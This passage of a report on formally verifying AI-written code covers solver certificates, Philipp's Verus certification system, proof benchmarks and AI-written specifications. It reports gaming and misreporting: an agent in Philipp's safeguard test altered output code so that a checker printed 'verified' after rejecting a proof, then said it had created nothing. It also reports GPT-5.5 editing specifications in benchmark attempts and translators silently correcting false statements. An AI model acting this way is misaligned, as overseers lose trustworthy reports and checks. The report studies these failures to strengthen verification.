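Some bypasses look like ordinary proof commands. Lean's `native_decide` settles a question by compiling a program, running it and trusting the answer. This is fast, but it adds the compiler and its libraries to the trusted base. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Ilunga's employer, the security company Trail of Bits, found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

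The fault was in a function that extracts part of a text. By its logical definition, the function should return an empty text for a request for one byte at an extremely large position, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. It was therefore possible to prove both that the result was empty and that it wasn't. Ilunga used this contradiction to obtain a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

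The kernel worked correctly throughout. It accepted the compiled program's answer because `native_decide` had supplied that answer as an axiom. `#print axioms` lists the extra axiom, so anyone who asked the third question would have noticed it. The check can't detect a valid proof of the wrong statement, because such a proof needs no extra axiom.

### Certificates for solver answers

Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus have a different weakness, because they normally accept a solver's bare "unsatisfiable". But a solver can also produce a certificate, a list of small steps leading to a contradiction, which a second program can check. Philipp explains the idea with four conditions on two statements, x and y:

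1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of true and false values satisfies all four. Anyone can confirm this by trying the four possible combinations, but with 100 statements there would be about 10³⁰. A certificate for the example needs only two more lines:

5. x (use 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (use 5, 3 and 4)

To check line 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Condition 1 then requires y to be true, which violates condition 2, so x must be true. To check line 6, the checker starts with x being true. Condition 3 then requires y to be true, which violates condition 4. The certificate lists the conditions to use at each step, so the checker never has to search. The checker can therefore be small enough to verify, however complicated the solver is.

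Verifying programs also involves arithmetic. In the largest-element function from the first section, the verifier must show that i ≤ n still holds after the loop increases i by one. It asks the solver whether i < n can be true before the increase while i + 1 > n is true after it. For whole numbers, these two conditions are:

n − i − 1 ≥ 0 and i − n ≥ 0

Adding the conditions gives −1 ≥ 0, which is impossible. The certificate only has to state how many times to add each condition, here once each, and the checker computes the sum.

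### Philipp's system and what it found

Philipp's system, published in November 2026, applies this method to Verus. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, modified the solver z3 to produce certificates and wrote verified programs to check them. For most certificates, two programs must agree, one generated from Isabelle and one written in Rust and verified with Verus. If z3 can't justify a step, the certificate contains a gap, and the checkers always reject a gap that the conclusion depends on. Philipp reviewed the specifications, but no person read the agents' code or proofs.

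Verus sent 3,726 queries to z3 while verifying 20 Rust packages, and the system certified all of z3's answers. Both main checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates. The other 16 queries involved operations on individual bits and went to a separate checker. The extra checking took about 22 minutes in total, roughly as long as the original verification.

The perfect score shows that the method can cover a real verifier, but the test favored the system. About 95% of the queries came from verifying the system's own three checkers, and the rest came from 17 small example packages, none written by outsiders. Philipp says the result doesn't predict how many queries from other Verus projects the system could certify.

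The agents also compared their checkers with existing tools and found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the proof checkers accepted a certificate whose only line was an unsupported contradiction. Another, drat-trim, read the number −010 as −8, because a leading zero marks base-eight notation in some programming languages. As a result, drat-trim treated "8 is true" and "10 is false" as contradictory.

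z3's error involved finite sets. Philipp asked for a set B that contains 0, has no elements other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four elements when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} works, but z3 answered that no such set exists. Verus never sends z3 queries about finite sets, so this bug couldn't have affected its proofs. A program verifier that did use them could have accepted a faulty program.

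Another solver, Sundance, ignored the commands that withdraw an earlier condition, so it produced a valid certificate for a contradiction that wasn't in the user's problem. A checker must therefore read the original problem instead of the solver's version.

### What Philipp's system still trusts

Certificates remove z3 from the trusted base for the certified queries. The system also confirms the last step of Verus's translation from code to formulas. Its users must still trust:

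- Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and the compilers;
- the earlier steps of Verus's translation, and its standard library;
- the programs that read the input and print the result;
- the specifications;
- the tools that stop agents from changing the specifications or hiding bypasses.

The second item is already known to be faulty. Philipp lists three bugs in the Verus version used, each of which allows a program with a false postcondition to pass without any visible bypass. In these cases z3's answers are correct, but Verus sends it the wrong query, so a certificate for z3's answer doesn't help. Philipp's own checkers avoid the affected features.

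Philipp also planted faults to test the system's safeguards. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary code and procedures around them failed in six ways. Agents could alter a protected specification by a route the guard didn't cover. The scanner missed two kinds of hidden bypass, empty tests counted as passes, and nothing forced agents to run the translation check. A change to the unverified output code could also make a checker print "verified" after rejecting a proof.

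An AI agent devised that last attack. Philipp had first asked agents to attack the system freely, but they mostly refused because of their safety training. One agent changed the output code before the experiment stopped, then reported that it had created nothing.

After repairs, the system caught all the planted faults. This is limited evidence because Philipp designed the repairs with those faults in mind. The guards also run under the same account as the agents, so an agent could disable them. Moving the guards to a separate account or machine would be an ordinary security measure, and the experiment gives a strong reason to do it.

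Four of the six internal reviews of the translation check found serious faults, although the check had reported complete success every time. But nearly all the reviewing agents used the same AI model as the agents that wrote the code, so they may have overlooked some of the same errors.

### Which tools have a second check

| Tool | Protection available in late 2026 | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
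| Lean | Several kernels, two of them verified | Answers from compiled programs |
| HOL Light | Candle, a verified version | Fewer users and AI tools than Lean |
| Isabelle | Small kernel, which can also recheck proofs from some solvers | The kernel itself has had bugs |
| Rocq | Kernel, plus a verified checker for some solver certificates | A larger kernel than the HOL systems have |
| Verus | Philipp's research system, tested on 20 packages | Most of the translation from code to formulas |
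| Dafny | Research tools that check part of the translation for some programs | Normal use trusts the solver and translator |
| F\* | None in normal use | Large checker and the solver z3 |

For pure true-or-false problems like the four-condition example, verified certificate checkers have existed for years and can be fast. On large certificates, Philipp's checker matched the speed of the fastest unverified checker with one thread and took about 40% as long with eight. Certificates for full program verification are harder because they must also cover arithmetic, data types and statements about every element of a list.

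The way a project uses a tool can weaken the protection the tool provides. Philipp points out that Ho and colleagues' AI-assisted proofs about Microsoft's cryptographic code use `native_decide` and a similar command for reasoning about bits. Part of their result therefore depends on Lean's compiler, even if every Lean kernel accepts the proofs.

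## Benchmark experiments: how often AI produces code with an accepted proof

Even a perfect proof checker is of little use for AI-written code unless AI systems can write proofs it accepts. Benchmarks measure this by giving models a fixed set of tasks and counting how many they complete. In September 2025, the best model completed 18% of a large set of Lean tasks. By October 2026, ordinary coding agents could complete every task in one Lean benchmark of short programs. Whole software projects are harder, and published scores for turning a written description into a verified program are still below 10%.

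### Three kinds of task

Scores depend heavily on what the benchmark supplies. Take the function from the first section that returns the largest element of a list:

- In a *proof-only* task, the model receives the specification and the finished code. It has to supply the loop invariant and any other hints the verifier needs.
- In a *vericoding* task, the model receives the specification and writes both the code and the proof. It can choose an algorithm that is easy to prove correct.
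- In an *end-to-end* task, the model receives a description such as "return the largest number in the list" and writes the specification, the code and the proof.

Most customers would ask for the end-to-end version. It is also the only version in which the model can get the specification wrong.

### The write-and-repair loop

Most experiments let the model see the verifier's complaints and try again. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used a simple form of this loop:

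1. The model receives a file with gaps where the code and proof belong, and fills the gaps.
2. A script rejects verification bypasses such as `assume(false)`. It also inserts the model's text into the original file, so the model can't alter the specification.
3. The verifier checks the completed file.
4. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to a limit of five attempts.

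Suppose a model writes the largest-element loop correctly but leaves out the invariant that no earlier element exceeds m. Dafny then reports that it can't prove the second part of the postcondition. The message points to the missing fact, so the model can add the invariant on its next attempt.

Letting a model see its failed proof and the error messages helps more than giving it extra fresh attempts. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 200 proof-only tasks in Verus. The model solved 10.5% of the tasks with one fresh attempt and 20.5% with ten. Ten attempts would have solved about 67% if each attempt had a 10.5% chance of success on every task, so the model was mostly failing on the same tasks repeatedly. When it could revise its failed proof using the errors, it solved 14.5% after one round of repair and 48.5% after ten.

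Step 2 is also necessary. On the full set of proof-only tasks, 36% of GPT-5.5's failures involved changing the specification or the code, when the task was only to add a proof. Some of these edits may have been careless, but a benchmark that didn't check for them would have counted some of these attempts as successes.

In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) extended the loop with a notebook of lessons from earlier attempts and a second model that checks for cheating the script might miss. They tested the system on 250 contest problems, each with a description and a Dafny specification. GPT-5.5 alone solved 11.6% in a single attempt, while AxDafny solved 56.4% with up to 20 attempts. AxDafny solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

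### The 2025 baseline

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of which AI had translated from other languages. They removed faulty specifications, set aside a large group of weaker ones, and then tested nine models on about 6,900 vericoding tasks.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
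| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column. A user could achieve them by running all nine models and using the verifier to pick out a correct answer, but the figures overstate what any one model could do.

The same caution applies to the paper's best-known claim, that success on proof-only Dafny tasks rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These tasks come from DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs with the invariants and other hints removed. The 68% was the best single model's score in June 2024, but the 96% combines results from several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, which is still a large improvement.

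### Why the languages differed

Harder tasks explain only part of the gap between languages. On versions of the same small collection of problems, Verina, GPT-5 scored 76% in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 14% in Lean.

Dafny and Verus leave routine steps to a solver, while Lean proofs usually have to spell out more of them. Dafny is also easier than Verus because its whole numbers have no size limit. Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size numbers, so the model must also prove that no calculation overflows and keep these numbers separate from the unlimited ones in specifications. A person writing Lean sees the remaining goals after every step, but the models in this experiment got feedback at most five times per task. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' Lean training data was mainly mathematics and included few programs.

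Verified code is scarce in any language. Breen and colleagues found about 400 million Python files on GitHub and only 120,000 Dafny files. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) therefore used AI to make more verified code. It started with 12,800 contest problems that already had Python solutions and tests, and a model wrote a Dafny specification for each.

Their system tests these specifications on inputs with known answers. For a function that detects palindromes, the specification should accept "true" for the input "aba" and reject "false". Once a specification passes, the system freezes it, and a model writes and repeatedly repairs the code and proof. This produced 2,751 verified programs. The researchers then divided the work into smaller exercises, such as repairing a failed proof, which gave them about 19,000 training examples.

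Training on these examples raised a small, 7-billion-parameter model's score on DafnyBench from 32.4% to 56.9%. On another benchmark, where models write verified Dafny programs from scratch, its score rose from 15.8% to 65.8%. On DafnyBench, the small model was still far behind Claude Opus 4.1, which had reached 89% without special training.

### Scores with newer models

Lean's disadvantage didn't last. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) tested four models released that year on Lean tasks, running each in an ordinary coding agent that could use Lean freely. In the same month, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported results for Claude Opus 5.5. The table compares the best scores with earlier ones for general-purpose models. Most of the earlier scores come from a comparison in *Eureka* (2026), which presents a proof-writing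 service.

| Benchmark | Task in the newer test | Earlier score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina: 189 short programs | Vericoding | Up to 20% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri: 77 classical algorithms | Vericoding | Up to 18% | 92% |
| NTP4VC: 600 logical conditions from real verified projects | Proof only | Up to 3% | 98% |
| VeriContest: about 1,000 contest problems | Proof only | 14% | 100% |

The two columns differ in tools and budgets as well as models. The earlier models got no feedback from the checker, though on three of the benchmarks they had several independent attempts at each task, and as many as 128 on Verina and AlgoVeri.

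The rise comes from better models as well as feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues tested several models in the same environment on the same ten theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten theorems at every setting except the lowest. Both are among Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models.

In Maestro, a coordinating agent directs several others and can abandon a failing plan. The system raised the AlgoVeri score to 75 or 76 of the 77 tasks, depending on the model. It also proved that 11 of the 600 NTP4VC conditions were false, so no agent could have scored 100% on that benchmark.

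One AlgoVeri task was to write a standard algorithm that finds the largest possible flow through a network. Two models wrote the textbook version, which passed every test, but the proof failed. An agent then found a network on which the code violated its specification, because the specification handles duplicate connections differently from the textbook. One of the models changed its code to match the specification and completed the proof. Li and colleagues present this as a bug that the tests missed. It could equally be a quirk in the specification, in which case the model changed its code to fit a definition that few users would expect.

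#### The VeriContest proofs

Serbanuta and colleagues work at Asymptotic, a company that verifies blockchain software. Their system translates the Rust code and its Verus specification into Lean, and agents then write the proofs. An agent had three hours and up to 40 official checks per theorem. The system rejected any proof that used `native_decide`, `sorry` or an extra axiom.

The agents proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The whole run cost $1,792, or about five cents per line of code, compared with half a person-day per line for seL4. This comparison overstates AI's advantage, because the contest programs are much simpler than an operating-system kernel and came with finished specifications.

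Translation can introduce errors. The team ran 658 of the translated specifications on the benchmark's tests, and agents reviewed all or samples of the rest. These checks found no specification that was wrong or weaker than the original. The translated programs also matched the Rust versions on all 19,555 test cases the team ran, though these covered only 105 problems.

The researchers also ran the benchmark's original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 49 within ten attempts, including 18 on the first. The model may have seen the published Verus proofs during training. Memorization is unlikely to explain the main result, though, because nobody had written Lean proofs for the benchmark's problems.

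#### Less complete results

AI agents still fail some tasks in other benchmarks. *AutoSpec* (2026) tested eight agents on 159 proof-only tasks about mechanically translated programs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 73%. All eight did worse on the more complex group of tasks.

The software around the model can also change the score. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports tests on 100 proofs from existing Lean projects. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its low-effort setting, completed all 100 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the paper's tools added. The same model completed 67 to 70 in another coding agent, OpenCode.

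### From words to verified Rust

VeriContest also includes the end-to-end task. A solution counts only if the code passes its tests, Verus accepts the proof, and the specification matches one that experts have reviewed. Xie and colleagues count a specification as a match if its precondition is equivalent to the reviewed one and its postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

GPT-5.5 had the best result of the ten models they tested, solving 6.76% of the problems. On the separate parts of the task, it wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2% and an accepted proof for 13.8%. If success on each part were independent, the combined rate would be:

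0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138 ≈ 7.7%

This is close to the real score. With a proof rate of 100%, the same calculation gives about 56%, so writing the specification would become the main obstacle. The estimate is rough, and newer models probably write better specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues tested only the proof task, so their result doesn't show how well models write specifications.

Many of the specification failures look easy to repair, because about 72% of GPT-5.5's failed specifications contained syntax errors, which Verus would report. The other failures, on about 12% of all problems, are more worrying because Verus could parse the specifications but they described the wrong behavior. A proof of such a specification can pass and still show very little. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, proved only that its answer contained two numbers.

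*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports end-to-end scores for the VeriContest problems taken from the website LeetCode. In an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 5.51% of these problems and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 1.88%, with one attempt per problem. The paper's own system, which uses Opus 4.7 with several cooperating agents and a repair loop, reached 7.79%. Repair probably helped, but the tests differed in too many ways to measure by how much.

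### Whole repositories

Real software consists of many functions that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 43 repositories, 30 written in Python and the rest in languages for verified code. It translates selected parts into Lean and supplies 2,705 specifications for 743 functions. An agent had 90 minutes to write the functions in a repository and prove that they met every specification.

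The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high-effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten specifications left unproved, often because the agent had missed a few facts that they all depended on.

Agents that completed a repository usually built a library of shared lemmas, which made up about three-quarters of the proof text. Among agents that didn't complete one, the pass rate was 84% for specifications that needed no lemmas and 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 8 of the 43 repositories and was still writing proofs when its time ran out. These results date from August 2026 and don't include the newest models, so scores may already have risen.

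### What the scores leave out

The programs in most of these benchmarks are short. Half of VeriContest's solutions have 33 lines or fewer, and a typical task in Bursuc and colleagues' collection needs under 100 lines. Performance on such programs is weak evidence of how well AI would do on a system the size of seL4.

Benchmark builders also tend to discard problems that are hard to verify. Xie and colleagues examined 3,654 contest problems and kept 1,006. They excluded 2,294 at the start, mostly because the problems required complex data structures or used features that Verus doesn't support. They dropped another 354 because an agent and a human expert couldn't complete the proof within about 40 minutes. Serbanuta and colleagues' agents therefore solved only problems that somebody had already verified.

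Flawed specifications can raise or lower benchmark scores. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of their 1,006 specifications before publishing the current version.

A specification can also reveal how to write the code. VeriContest's specification for reversing the digits of a number defines the answer with a small recursive program that does almost the same arithmetic as the solution, so a model could copy the method instead of inventing one. In practice, though, formal specifications seemed to hinder models more than they helped. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 77% of VeriContest's problems from the specification alone, compared with 97.5% from a description in words, and most models' errors were in syntax.

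Few of the specifications limit running time or memory. AxDafny produced verified programs for 127 of the easy and medium contest problems, but only 38 passed the original contest's tests after conversion to Python. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Breen and colleagues blame slow algorithms for some of these failures and Dafny's inefficient conversion to Python for others. In Vero, agents also sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to verify.

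These experiments largely omit concurrent programs, in which several tasks run at once and can interfere with one another. Xie and colleagues excluded them, and Ye and colleagues found existing proofs about them too hard to translate into Lean at a manageable size. The experiments also don't test whether an agent can keep a proof working as the software changes, which Ye and colleagues leave for future work.

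## Specification experiments: whether AI-written specifications say what was meant

Suppose an AI writes the largest-element function from the first section, along with a postcondition that requires only a result of zero or more. A program that returns 0 for every list would pass verification. Given the list [5, 3, 7], it would return 0 instead of 7, even though its proof is valid. This example comes from Vempaty and colleagues.

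Most benchmarks in the previous section avoided this problem by supplying the specification. When researchers had AI systems write the specifications, they often found faults in a quarter or more of them. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models make far fewer mistakes when translating short mathematical statements, but the experiments on writing software specifications didn't test them.

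### Proofs with little to prove

A project's specification file can define "largest element" correctly, but if the function's postcondition doesn't refer to that definition, Dafny won't check the function against it. Vempaty and colleagues therefore separate three checks: whether Dafny accepts the program, whether the postcondition refers to a definition in the separate specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement.

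They applied the first two checks to a Dafny pipeline that other researchers published in 2025. They reran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition at all, 3.4% had one that didn't refer to the specification, and 1.9% had one that referred to it. On two other benchmarks, 2.7% and 2.3% of accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the specification.

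For most of these programs, Dafny had proved little more than that the function would finish without certain basic errors. A likely cause is the pipeline's prompt, which gave an example function that had no postcondition, along with some expected results to check when the program runs. The model's programs followed the same pattern.

Vempaty and colleagues don't call the other 98.1% meaningless. A programmer can write a complete postcondition directly in the function, such as "the result equals 2 × x", and it fails the second check because it names no outside definition. A useless postcondition can pass by naming a definition that is true of everything. Many of the programs were also correct, but the evidence for that is that 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. The 94.7% matters more, because a function without a postcondition has no proof that its result is right.

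Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every function to pass the second check, but 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on the LeetCode problems in VeriContest. Weak specifications, slow code, mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or faulty tests could explain these failures, which the researchers didn't sort by cause.

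The remaining 1,316 VeriContest programs passed their tests, so their specifications give clearer evidence. Only 535 of them (41%) also passed the benchmark's specification checks. The other 781 were proved to meet something other than the reviewed requirement, or at least something the checks couldn't match to it.

### Too weak and too strict

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible mistakes with a search task. Given a sorted list and a number k, a program must return the first position of k, or −1 if k isn't in the list. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the answer is 1, because positions start at 0.

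| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each number must be larger than the one before | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers |
| Precondition too loose | The list need not be sorted | A correct program for sorted lists can't be verified |
| Postcondition too strict | The result must be a position in the list, never −1 | No program can be verified for lists without k |
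| Postcondition too loose | Any position that holds k will do | A program that returns 3 passes |

A precondition that is too strict or a postcondition that is too loose is more dangerous, because a wrong program can pass. The opposite mistakes, a loose precondition or a strict postcondition, usually make the proof fail, so someone will look into them. But the cause can be hard to find. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a proof may also fail because the prover wasn't good enough.

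Agarwal and colleagues gave six AI agents 581 tasks from the programming-contest website Codeforces. For each task, the agent wrote a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, which the researchers tested by running them on examples. Many examples came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21% and 26%, often failing because of syntax errors.

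Tests that include only valid inputs and correct outputs can miss loose specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% on such tests, but its score fell to 58% when the researchers added examples that a specification should reject. The model could often write a correct program for a problem even when its specification was wrong. The researchers had results for 187 tasks where the model wrote a wrong specification and each input has a single correct output, and it solved 153 of them in Python.

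*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with older models, such as GPT-4o. The models wrote specifications and proofs for 762 small Rust functions, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the results. The researchers then tested each accepted specification on examples, checked whether it was trivial, and used Verus to try to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

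The other 57.7% are not necessarily wrong, because Verus may fail to prove two specifications equivalent when they are. The researchers had firmer evidence of faults in about 24% of the accepted specifications, which either failed an example or were proved trivial. If the reference specifications are right, the true share of faulty specifications is between about 24% and 57.7%.

Only 104 of the 7,081 specifications (1.5%) were vacuous, meaning they had an impossible precondition or a postcondition that is always true. Omissions were more common. One function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists, but the AI's postcondition required only that the result have the right length. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. A simple search for vacuous specifications won't find such omissions.

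### Experiments on mathematics

Several careful experiments concern the translation of mathematics into Lean, where small changes of wording can matter as much as they do in software. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a largest value, which means that some point x has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If a translator swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", the statement says only that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. A postcondition for the largest-element function could go wrong in the same way if it required only that every element have some element at least as large.

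In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) examined how AI systems translate false statements. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had an AI alter each one slightly to make it false. Eight AI systems then translated both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of a false statement should also be false, so proving the translation shows that it is unfaithful.

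In one altered step, x had to satisfy 3ˣ = 5, which has a real solution between 1 and 2. The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies the equation. The false conclusion therefore followed from an impossible assumption, and Lean accepted the proof. The same translator had correctly used real numbers for the unaltered step.

Cornish and colleagues call this "silent correction", and all four of the small models trained specifically for translation did it often. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct statements, was also the most prone to it on the harder problems. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it much less. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the specialised models for statements that could be proved. If so, a similar model given contradictory software requirements might drop one of them, even though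 the customer needs to know about the contradiction. Cornish and colleagues suggest testing software specifications this way but haven't done so.

Feedback from a checker can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean and two AI judges assess the results. Without tools, the model produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. When it received Lean's error messages and could try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback greatly increased the number of accepted translations, but the number that compiled but were not accepted also rose, from 9 to 76.

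With all its tools, the agent got 87.2% of the statements to compile. The judges accepted 57.7% of all the statements and rejected the 29.5% that compiled but did not pass. Human reviewers examined every rejection and confirmed real errors in 23.8% of all the statements. In one example, the textbook says that a nonempty set of matrices must contain the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The Lean version of the statement is therefore false, because a set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but does not contain the identity matrix.

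The newest models did much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% for each. That figure understates their accuracy, because a second review by newer models classed only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors. The results still call for some caution because Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, both models may have seen the textbooks during training, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

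These percentages don't carry over directly to software. Textbook theorems are usually precise and known to be true, whereas customers often leave software requirements unstated. But a programmer can run many software specifications on examples, which is rarely possible for a theorem about infinite objects. The types of mistake are more likely to carry over, because default values, missing conditions and impossible assumptions cause trouble in any formal language.

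### Models of whole systems

A specification for a large system is often a model, a simplified description of the system's states and the steps between them. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked four AI models from 2025 to write such descriptions of real software in TLA⁺, a language for systems in which many processes run at once.

To compare a description with the real system, the researchers added logging to the code, ran it and checked whether the description allowed each recorded step. They define conformance as the share of the code's logged actions that ran without a mismatch.

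The simplest system was a spinlock, 213 lines of code that make processes wait for a shared resource. All four AI models described it with perfect syntax and scored 80% to 100% on conformance. Results were far worse for the 2,159 lines of code that keep copies of the Etcd database in agreement. Three of the models failed the syntax check. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4, had perfect syntax but scored only 7.7% on conformance.

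Cheng and colleagues also had the models translate the code statement by statement, using conventional program analysis to keep the steps in order. This raised conformance to 100% for every spinlock description, and to 15.4% for Claude's description of Etcd. Translation helps because it keeps the AI close to the code. When the models wrote freely, they sometimes imitated well-known textbook descriptions and left out details specific to the system. The low scores for Etcd are probably out of date, given how quickly models have improved at related tasks.

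An accurate translation of code reproduces its bugs, so it can't establish what the code should do. Someone must state the requirements separately, for example that two processes never hold the lock at once. In this experiment, the researchers supplied those properties. The AI-written descriptions violated 8.3% of the properties about what must never happen and 41.9% of those about what must eventually happen, such as a process releasing its lock. The Rust-to-Lean translation behind the VeriContest proofs was much more reliable, but it too started from specifications that experts had reviewed.

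### Running specifications on examples

A more direct remedy is to run the specification on correct and incorrect outputs, as Bakšys and colleagues did for ATLAS. For the list [5, 3, 7], the postcondition "the result is zero or more" accepts the incorrect output 0 as well as the correct output 7, which shows that it is too weak.

Wang and colleagues measured how many mistakes such tests catch. They took specifications that they had proved equivalent to the references and planted small faults, such as deleting a condition or changing n ≥ 0 to n > 0. They kept 943 altered versions that Verus still accepted. The tests caught 771 of them, or 81.8%, but the rate depended heavily on the type of fault.

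| Planted fault | Number | Caught by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition too loose | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition too loose | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition too strict | 72 | 0 |

The last row came out this way because Verus had proved that the existing program met the stricter postcondition, and the "good" outputs came from a program that behaves the same way. For example, a task might accept any position of k in a list, while the postcondition requires the first. If the program always returns the first position, no test based on its outputs will reveal that the postcondition is too strict. This does no harm until someone replaces the program with one that correctly returns a different position, and the proof fails.

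Missing about a fifth of the loose postconditions is more serious, because they let wrong programs pass. Better examples would catch more of them. Agarwal and colleagues found that the contestants' hacks exposed mistakes that Codeforces's official tests had missed, and that scores kept falling as they added tests, though by less each time.

### Checking whether only one answer is possible

The first section proved that the largest-element specification allows only one answer. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, turn that kind of proof into an automatic check. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input. With P as the precondition and Q as the postcondition, the main condition to prove is:

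If P(x), Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) all hold, then y₁ = y₂.

Their tool writes a short program that calls the function twice with the same input, and Dafny tries to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny checks calls using only the function's specification, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the specification allows only one result for each input.

If the proof fails, the tool looks for evidence that the specification is weak. It alters the function's code and reruns the verifier, as Fonseca and colleagues did, but it also searches for an input on which the original and an altered version that passed give different results. One function in the collection should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap exceeds a given distance, but its postcondition required only a result of zero or more. The tool replaced the function's code with a line that returns 0. Both versions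 pass verification, but for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum gap of 1, the original returns 462 and the altered version returns 0.

Anyone can confirm such a result by rerunning Dafny, without trusting the tool that found it. That tool settled 91.3% of 3,910 functions automatically, and the researchers produced certificates for the rest. They compared their results with the labels in two existing benchmarks. In one, an AI had written specifications that were supposed to be strong, but 70.2% of those the researchers could compare most directly were weak.

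A strong specification can still be wrong. For example, "the result is the smallest element of the list" allows exactly one answer, but it is wrong for a function meant to return the largest element. Checking a specification's strength also won't reveal a precondition that excludes inputs people care about. A weak specification is sometimes right, because some tasks have several acceptable answers. The check is most useful when a team knows that its task has only one acceptable answer.

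### AI judges

Asking an AI whether a specification matches the requirement takes little effort and needs no examples, but it is unreliable. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that Agarwal and colleagues had shown to be wrong.

A judge's alarms also become less informative as the writer improves. Let e be the share of specifications that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors as:

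e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose m and f are both 10%. If 30% of the specifications are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, just 8% of rejections are real errors, so reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms and might start to ignore rejections. The share of wrong specifications among those the judge accepts would fall from 4.5% to about 0.1%, but the lower figure holds only if the judge catches the remaining errors as easily as the earlier ones.

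*claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) describes a tool meant to make the judge's task easier. One model translates the specification back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, so it can't read the intended meaning into the formal text. A separate judge then compares the translation with the requirement. But the benefit shrank with stronger judges that could also see the specification, and for the strongest it was less than one percentage point.

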